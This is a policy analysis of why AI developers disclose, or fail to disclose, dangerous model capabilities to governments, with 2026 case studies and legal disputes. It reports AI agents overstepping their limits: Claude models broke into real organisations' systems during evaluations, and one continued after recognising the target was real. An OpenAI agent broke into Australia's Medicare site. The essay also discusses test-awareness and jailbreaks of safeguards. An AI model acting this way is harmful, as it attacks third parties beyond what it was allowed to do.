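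Milgrom's result depends on the strong, explicit assumption that the decision-maker can verify the claim "I have reported everything I know". *Not Only What but also When* (Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2011) lists the usual conditions for full disclosure: everyone knows that the sender has information, disclosing it costs nothing, and the receiver can verify it. Often none of these conditions holds for frontier developers. Officials may not know that a model exists or that its developer has tested it, disclosure may reveal trade secrets, and checking a claim about a model may require access to the model itself.

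In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not harm their company's future earnings. His answer, as presented in Guttman and colleagues' version of his model, is that investors are unsure whether a manager has learned anything, and a manager with no news cannot prove it. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

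Suppose the example also includes four developers who have not tested their models. Their models would also score 1, 2, 3 and 4, but nobody knows which is which, and these developers cannot prove that they have no results. The tested developers with scores of 1 and 2 still report, and the other six developers stay silent. The four untested models' scores add up to 10, and the two silent tested developers have a 3 and a 4, so the average for the silent group is 17 divided by 6, or about 2.8. The developers with a 3 and a 4 would look worse than that if they reported. Even officials who reason perfectly cannot tell these two from the developers who have nothing to report.

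*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests sometimes give inconclusive results. He announces the good results and withholds the bad ones, so when he is silent, buyers cannot tell whether the result was bad or inconclusive. A developer is often in this position. If a model fails to carry out a cyberattack in a test, it may be incapable of the attack, or the testers may have set up the test badly.

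A developer can also give officials more facts than they can take in. Milgrom shows that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman may report the most favourable ones. A wary buyer then assumes that each unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a developer has 50 test results and a small government team can study only ten. The team should expect to see the ten most reassuring results and assume that the other 40 are at least as worrying as the worst of the ten.

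People are often not wary enough when someone withholds information. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, ran experiments in which one player could reveal or withhold a piece of information and a second player had to act on it. The first players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many of the second players were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Officials seldom get such feedback, because they may never learn what a developer left out.

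Even a suspicious official may not be able to do much. Grossman's buyers punish a silent seller by paying less for his apples, but officials in a voluntary scheme have weaker ways to punish a silent developer, so the developer has less reason to disclose what it knows.

### What silence is worth: an illustrative calculation

Suppose officials think that 10% of new models are dangerous. Of 1,000 models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. Suppose also that developers report only dangerous models, because they cannot prove that the others are safe. The numbers are invented, and there are far fewer frontier models in reality, but they make the effect of a developer's silence easy to work out.

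Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so officials initially estimate a 10% chance that any given model is dangerous. If developers report all 100, the 900 models without a report are all safe. If developers report only half, 50 of the 950 models without a report are dangerous. The chance that a model without a report is dangerous is then about 5.3%, roughly half the officials' original estimate.

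Now suppose an independent tester examines the 950 models. The test catches 80% of the dangerous ones and raises no false alarms. It finds 40 of the 50 and misses 10. Of the 910 models with neither a report nor an alarm, 10 are dangerous, or about 1.1%. In general, if p is the share of models that are dangerous, r the share of dangerous models that developers report, and c the share of the rest that the test catches, the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous is:

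p(1 − r)(1 − c) / [p(1 − r)(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

The test would help a lot even if developers reported nothing. It would miss 20 of the 100 dangerous models, so 20 of the remaining 920 models, or about 2.2%, would be dangerous. If developers instead reported half their dangerous models and nobody tested the rest, the share would be 5.3%, more than twice as high.

But the tester needs access to the models. If developers let it examine only half of those they have not reported, and the dangerous ones are evenly spread, it sees 25 dangerous models and catches 20. That leaves 30 dangerous models among 930, or about 3.2%. The result would be worse if developers withheld the models that worried them most.

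Officials also do not know what share of dangerous models their developers report. If there were 1,000 models a year and officials expected 100 reports, receiving only 50 could make them suspicious. With only a few frontier models a year, receiving no reports might mean that every model was safe, that someone was hiding a dangerous one, or that a developer did not know its model was dangerous.

### When the developer does not know either

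Anthropic provided an example of that last possibility in July 2026, when OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face prompted it to review its own tests of cyberattack skills (Fortune, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff began the review on 23 July and eventually covered 141,006 test runs. By 24 July they had found three incidents in which the company's Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April.

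The exercises required the models to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, the model Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took login details and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another exercise, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the remaining incident, an internal research model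 scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic and Irregular had not noticed them either, although Anthropic already had the evidence in its records of the tests. A promise to report every known incident would therefore have produced no report in April, even if Anthropic had kept it.

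In the calculation above, it makes no difference to officials whether a silent developer is ignorant or dishonest. If developers report every danger they know about but know about only half, the chance that an unreported model is dangerous is still 5.3%. The remedies differ, because penalties for concealment may make a dishonest developer report more but do nothing about dangers it has not found. Anthropic says that checking all internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A developer's ignorance is partly a choice, because it decides how hard to look for dangers, which is a hidden action that officials cannot observe.

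The case also shows that disclosure can help other developers, a benefit missing from the apple seller example. They learned from OpenAI's announcement what to look for, and Anthropic found incidents it might otherwise have missed for months.

Developers face a further difficulty if models behave differently when they recognise a test, because a model could pass and then misbehave in real use. In Anthropic's incidents, the models instead treated real systems as part of an exercise. Mythos 5 at first wrote in its reasoning that uploading the package would be wrong on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was real, but continued.

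Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents that were not a controlled comparison. The incidents do show that a model can misjudge whether it is being tested, and that this judgement can affect what it does. A developer with thousands of test results may therefore still not know how the model will behave outside tests, and officials who received all those results would have the same problem.

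### What governments know that developers do not

Governments also keep secrets from developers. A developer can look for intruders in its own network, but an intelligence service might discover a theft by intercepting the thieves' messages or recruiting someone who works with them. It might learn who has the weights while the developer still believes they are safe. The developer, however, would know much better what the thieves could do with the weights. Kwon and Casper note that foreign states may make internal models a high priority for espionage because these can be more capable than any model on sale.

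Officials may also know more than developers about foreign AI programmes, which matters to a developer weighing a pause against its rivals' progress. Barnett writes that states might hide AI chips in military data centres or run classified research programmes. He suggests that intelligence agencies could search for secret training runs spread over many small sites. Recruitment of leading researchers might also reveal a secret programme, because relatively few people can do such work. Barnett is considering how countries might enforce a future ban, so his discussion is not evidence of what governments know now.

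An intelligence agency that learns of a theft from a developer may have good reasons not to tell the developer. A warning could expose an informant or reveal that the agency can read a foreign government's messages. A developer that hears nothing therefore can't tell whether there was no theft, the agency missed it, or the agency is protecting its source. Officials have the same trouble interpreting a developer's silence.

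## Why would a company keep the executive branch informed?

Developers sometimes tell officials about a dangerous model when no law requires it, even though this gives the officials a reason to interfere with their business. In spring 2026, Anthropic warned American officials about Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced that April, before giving it to any customer. In September, OpenAI told the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website. The government might never have discovered the break-in otherwise. The companies may have felt a duty to speak up, but they also had selfish reasons, because officials can do a lot for a company they trust.

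### What goodwill buys

Officials often have some choice about how to treat a company, and if they trust it, they may accept a promise to fix a problem instead of opening an investigation. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) attributed the clash partly to personalities and poor communication. Trump softened after meeting Dario Amodei at the G7 summit, and said on 21 June that he no longer saw Amodei as a national security threat, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. White House officials have a motive to blame the company's manners rather than their own decision, but if they are even partly right, a better relationship might have spared Anthropic the restrictions.

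The government is also a large customer. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies bypass the label and use Mythos. The model's usefulness probably mattered more than Anthropic's candour. A source close to the talks told Axios that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without it.

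A developer that sells worldwide needs the Commerce Department to let foreigners use its models. It may also want federal help with getting permits for data centres and their power supply, or with keeping out foreign spies. A company in regular contact with officials is also more likely to hear about a planned restriction in time to argue against it.

A company that keeps the executive branch informed may also help write the rules. In June, Anthropic was working with the White House on a shared way to rate failures of a model's safeguards, according to IBTimes UK, which cited Politico. The ratings would reflect how far someone had got past the safeguards, what abilities they had reached and whether there were real consequences. Anthropic would then have a say in the standard officials use to judge its models.

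### What disclosure costs

Officials who learn about a dangerous model may ask the company to wait. On 30 April the administration told Anthropic that it opposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, according to AI Law Wiki's *News White House Opposes Anthropic Mythos 2026* (2026). Officials worried about misuse, but the government also had an interest as a user of the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reported that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without slowing the model down for federal agencies.

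Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported in June that senior officials had discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had suggested his company might give the government shares voluntarily. The report did not link these talks to any one disclosure. Still, the more a company persuades officials that its technology is vital to national security, the more easily they can argue that the state should own part of the company.

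Confidential information can also leak. General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA, privately told Senator Mark Warner about authorised tests of Mythos on government networks. Warner then told a Senate hearing on 11 June that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Social media posts described the tests as a real attack on the NSA. An unnamed official later said that the model had found certain flaws within hours, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

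The worst consequence for the company may be new rules. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* argues that an "ad hoc licensing regime" has been replacing the Trump administration's hands-off approach since June. Rules that bind every developer hurt the company that prompted them much less than restrictions on that company alone, because its rivals have to follow them too.

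### A rule for deciding

A simple rule combines these gains and costs. Let D be the cost to the company of the government's reaction if it tells officials now, and B the value of the goodwill it earns by telling them. Let P be the cost if it stays silent and officials find out, and q the chance that they do. Telling costs D − B, and silence costs q × P on average. A company that considers only its own interests therefore tells officials when:

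D − B < qP

Suppose D is $20 million, B is $5 million and P is $100 million. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Telling the executive branch then costs the company D − B, or $15 million. If the chance of discovery is 10%, silence costs $10 million on average, so the company keeps quiet. If the chance is 30%, silence costs $30 million on average, so the company tells. The two options cost the same when the chance of discovery is 15%.

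Without any goodwill, the company would start telling officials at a 20% chance of discovery, so goodwill makes a modest difference in this example. If officials had no chance of finding out, the company would tell them only if goodwill were worth more than everything it would lose from their reaction. Friendly relations are therefore a weak substitute for the ability to discover secrets. Suppose a government test, a leak to a journalist and a whistleblower each have an independent 6% chance of exposing the danger. None would be enough alone to make the company tell officials, but the chance that at least one exposes the danger is 1 − 0.94³, or about 17%, which is enough.

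Officials can also discourage candour by overreacting to it. If D rises to 40, the company tells them only when the chance of discovery exceeds 35%.

A company can also wait to tell officials until it has more facts or a repair to offer. Suppose a four-week wait would cut D from 20 to 10 without changing the goodwill the company earns. If the chance of discovery is 2% a week, or about 8% over the four weeks, the expected loss from waiting is about 12, compared with 15 from telling them now. If the chance is 5% a week, the expected loss from waiting is about 23, and the company should tell them at once.

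The rule doesn't count the effects on anyone outside the company. For example, an early warning might let officials prevent 50 of damage to hospitals and banks. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the company still saves 10 by keeping quiet, even though other people lose 50.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published assessment of Mythos Preview, says staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026. The company was worried enough about the model's likely abilities that it first spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage internal systems. In testing, the model could on its own find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

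Anthropic has not published the date when it first told the government. By 29 March, 33 days after internal use began, it was privately warning top officials, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer, put the gap at "about a month". The two accounts are consistent, but officials may have heard before Axios did, and Kasten's remark includes no source.

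When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, a company official told Nextgov/FCW (*Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations*, 2026) that the company had briefed senior government officials before any outside release. Anthropic had also held discussions with CAISI and with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American infrastructure from hackers. The official said that involving the government early had been "a priority from the start". If Kasten is right, the government was involved early relative to the release, but after Anthropic had already been using the model internally for about a month.

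The warnings had a large effect, but the response was disorderly. After a White House briefing in April, Vice President JD Vance held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies. He feared that small-town banks, hospitals and water plants could not withstand attacks by such models, according to *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a Wall Street Journal report reposted by Sarkari Forms. Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos by 19 April, but that CISA still had no access to it two days later. In June, technology leaders at federal agencies still lacked clear White House directions on how to get and use the model, according to Kelley and DiMolfetta's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026).

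Under the rule, Anthropic had strong reason to tell officials before the April announcement. They were practically certain to find out, because Anthropic was about to share the model with Apple, Google, Microsoft and others through Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, and Fortune had already obtained an unpublished blog post about it. Even a selfish company would therefore have briefed them. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a public-spirited reason, that "the government has to know about this stuff", according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026), but the briefings are consistent with either motive.

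The weeks when only staff used the model are a better test, because secrecy was easier then. If Kasten is right, the government knew nothing during those weeks. Anthropic may have been hiding the model, or may have needed time to find out what the model could do.

Anthropic's warnings did not persuade everyone. Futurism's *Myth or Mythos* reports that David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote that people were wondering whether the company was the industry's "boy who cried wolf". Officials who think a warning is marketing will not be very grateful to the company for it.

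The briefings didn't protect Anthropic in June either. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, had got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted methods of cyberattack, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. IBTimes UK, citing Fortune, said that these concerns triggered the Commerce Department's order. Customers and rivals can also report a developer to the government.

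The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that the Pentagon imposed its earlier sanctions to punish Anthropic for refusing to let it use the company's models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A White House official told Axios that the June clash had nothing to do with that dispute. But if EFF is right about the sanctions, a company that tells officials everything may still lose their goodwill by refusing a request.

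### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics website on 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia). The company was running the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, and had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get private data from another health agency, the agent found a way into the Medicare site and retrieved non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

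OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August, during the review of old test runs that followed the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed on 15 September that the flaw was real, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

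At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the company's response "not good enough". He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

The rule predicts that OpenAI would say nothing when the chance of discovery was so low. Perhaps the chance was higher than Kwon's answer suggests. Many employees may have known, and OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Any of them could have gone public and led Australian officials to ask questions. OpenAI may also have felt obliged to warn the victim, a motive the rule leaves out. The delay is easier to explain, because a company that is unlikely to be caught can wait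 for more facts, and the flaw that stayed open in the meantime put Australia at risk rather than OpenAI.

OpenAI sent the news of the break-in to a generic inbox. Kwon said staff had seen the break-in as a technical matter and had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. But the company knew how to reach ministers. An email released by Australia's industry department, DISR (2026), shows OpenAI giving officials confidential advance notice of a new Australian office and inviting a minister to comment. In 2025 it had also asked for Kwon to meet Katy Gallagher, according to the Department of Finance's *Ministerial Meeting Brief*. Gallagher was the finance minister, and by November 2026 she was also responsible for government services.

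OpenAI's late warning hurt the company. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, and the government set up a taskforce and considered further regulation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI would now notify victims even before it fully understood an incident. It had recently told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. Better monitoring made the faster warning possible, but OpenAI had also learned how much a delay could harm it.

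### What private briefings leave out

The company decides what goes into a briefing. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version of its risk report on Mythos. It let its technical staff see them and planned to show them to some outside reviewers, who could comment on the cuts. The reviewers make it harder to hide something important, but they cannot comment on tests that Anthropic never ran. In *AI 2027*, the developer OpenBrain assures the government that an early model will refuse malicious requests, but it has no reliable way to check.

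Even an honest briefing may be wrong. OpenAI's email to Services Australia said it had found no evidence that its agent had accessed credentials. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* later reported that the agent had viewed some credentials. OpenAI may have learned more after sending the email, or the newspaper may have been mistaken. Officials need their own access to the evidence to settle such questions.

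Close contact can also give companies too much influence over the officials who are supposed to restrain them, a problem economists call regulatory capture. In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it mainly serves their interests. A rule may be worth a fortune to a few companies while costing each voter very little, so the companies study it closely and lobby hard, while most voters never hear of it.

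Officials depend on AI developers for knowledge of the models, which gives developers an additional advantage. Developers also lobby, and lobbying reportedly cut the review period in Trump's June order from 90 days to 30, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Transformer reported that OpenAI proposed requiring CAISI to evaluate the most capable models but giving it no power to block them. Officials may also have money at stake. Transformer said that ten members of the administration might hold up to $43.8 million of stock in SpaceX or xAI.

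None of this proves regulatory capture. Thirty days might be long enough for a good test, and a company can be right about a rule that affects it. Developers also disagree about regulation. Anthropic has given money to a political group that wants tighter rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has donated to one that opposes them. Stigler's theory applies best when an industry agrees on what it wants. But all developers would benefit if officials came to rely on them for facts and stopped gathering their own.

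Briefings to the president's staff also leave many other people uninformed. California's emergency services office (Cal OES) published a bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on 28 April, three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. The bulletin relied partly on a security company's account of what Anthropic had said. The small hospitals and water plants that Vance worried about were even less likely to have been briefed. A new administration may also inherit little of what its predecessor learned in private conversations. And officials may want secrecy for their own reasons. In emails about the Medicare breach, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready.

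### The case for telling officials first

Publishing everything at once could be much worse. When Anthropic announced Mythos, 99% of the flaws it had found remained unfixed, according to Cyber Daily. Publishing their details would have helped attackers immediately, while defenders still had to write and install fixes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the delay now comes from checking flaws, telling the people responsible and fixing the software, rather than from finding the flaws.

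A private warning can also reach people who can act on it before the company has decided what to tell the public. Early access let American intelligence agencies look for weaknesses in their most sensitive systems. Services Australia confirmed the Medicare flaw and strengthened its defences before the prime minister announced the breach.

This argument justifies a delay long enough to fix the flaw. It also applies much better to a particular software vulnerability than to the general news that a model is dangerous. Anthropic could tell the public in April that Mythos was unusually good at hacking without revealing which programs were vulnerable.

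## What can the executive force a developer to do under existing law?

No American statute gives the president a general power to order a company to stop using an AI model. Officials who want to restrain a developer must rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as keeping technology away from foreign armies or protecting military computers from sabotage. In 2026 the Trump administration used such laws against Anthropic twice, with opposite aims. In March the Pentagon shut the company out of defence work after it refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its models. In June the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two models, apparently because officials thought the safeguards were too weak.

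### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad, on grounds of national security or foreign policy. Most of these controls apply to items on a published list. The department can also tell a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a licence, without holding a hearing or giving advance notice. Nvidia got such a letter in August 2022 about selling its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia.

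The controls also apply inside the United States. If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose.

A company that objects can apply for a licence and appeal within the department if officials refuse. Going to court is harder because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge arbitrary decisions by officials. A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but judges are often reluctant to second-guess officials on national security.

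### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the two are versions of one underlying model. Fable was on general release with safeguards against misuse. Mythos lacked some of those safeguards, and fewer customers had it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

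Lutnick's letter forbade Anthropic to give either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Bloomberg saw the letter, and Business Standard carried its report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Dasgupta (2026), in *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive*, identifies the legal basis as the Export Administration Regulations, the department's export rules. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence work, but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

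The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for every customer that night. To keep serving Americans, it would have had to determine the nationality of each user, including people who reached the models through other companies' software.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) set out the company's objections the same day. Officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was to ask Fable to read some code and fix the flaws in it. The company had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known. It said that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak.

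Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet build a model that resists every jailbreak. It had tried to make jailbreaks narrow or difficult, and to catch the people who used them. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, hardly any developer could release a new model. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute and based on technical facts. Critics also protested the order in an open letter.

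The first objection depends on Anthropic's own account of evidence that outsiders have not seen. The second is stronger because it holds however serious this jailbreak was. Rival models had the same general weakness, and the order left them on sale.

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns. By 1 July Anthropic was restoring access. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) points out that the department had never explained the controls, so other developers could not learn which safeguards would satisfy it.

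The order also left open whether answering a foreigner's question counts as exporting the model. A customer who asks Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. In 2009 the department advised that selling computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic could have argued that answering questions is not an export either, but the department withdrew the order before any court ruled on the point.

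### The government as a customer

The Pentagon can put conditions in its contracts, and a company can turn down the work. In 2018, after protests by its staff, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) sees the dispute with Anthropic as a return of the same tensions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

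Two statutes also let officials exclude a supplier as a "supply chain risk". Section 3252 applies when "an adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, such as one used for intelligence or for commanding troops. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 applies when "any person" might sabotage a product, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, describes the 2018 act as rarely used. A designation under that act could extend to civilian agencies after a review, according to a Reuters report in Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

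Before excluding a supplier, the defense secretary must find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier can then challenge the decision in court. Neither statute lets officials bar a company from selling to private customers.

### Anthropic's two limits

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

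In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to make Claude available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI would make possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

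Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might declare it essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

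Anthropic received formal notices under both statutes on 4 March. They were based on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Amodei, described the company as hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security. The same day, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote that they were "very close here".

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a model already running on Pentagon systems, and argued instead that the company might sabotage the next version. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argued more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces too much uncertainty when a critical supplier keeps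 control over lawful uses of its product. Commanders do need to know in advance whether their software will work, but that is a better reason to buy from another supplier than to punish the first supplier's other customers.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in California over Section 3252 and one in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, over the 2018 act. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, and the government appealed, according to Anthropic's brief to the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes the order. The judges thought the danger of courts managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war outweighed the financial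 risk to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage, and that a supplier which openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures, because the record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the under secretary for intelligence. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand.

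Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's instruction to all agencies exceeded his constitutional powers, because Anthropic had not shown that it did. However, Lawfare, a website on law and national security, had found no apparent statutory basis for the instruction. Lin also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, when two of the three judges upheld the designation under the 2018 act. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating the product, whether or not Anthropic meant any harm, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The majority also concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term rather than for its views, as MeriTalk's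 *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reported.

The judges disagreed partly because the statutes differ and partly because they viewed Anthropic's control over Claude differently. Lin found that the company could not view the Pentagon's requests to Claude, change the model once it was running or switch it off. The two limits were only promises in a contract. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in Washington, replied in effect that Anthropic could train the limits into the next version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the majority also relied on earlier incidents in which Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

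Both courts may be partly right about motive. The Pentagon may have wanted to drop a supplier that rejected its terms, and officials may also have wanted to punish a critic. The first motive could explain why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it can't easily explain why Hegseth tried to stop every military contractor from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute authorized that order.

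The Washington ruling matters for safety because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that contractors would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The tech industry group CCIA called the decision troubling, and its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points even though Congress's own words show which threats it meant.

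On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to any contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

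In California, Lin made her injunction permanent. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said the government would probably appeal, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* later reported no further action in the California case. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude off its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, according to the Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

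### Wartime production and emergency powers

In February Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to fill orders he considers necessary for national defence ahead of its other orders. He can also demand information from companies and direct how they allocate materials, services and facilities.

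Anthropic could have argued that the act obliges a company to serve the government first, but not to make a product it does not sell, such as a version of Claude without the two limits. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide the question. Judge Lin thought the threat undermined Hegseth's case for the designation, because it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

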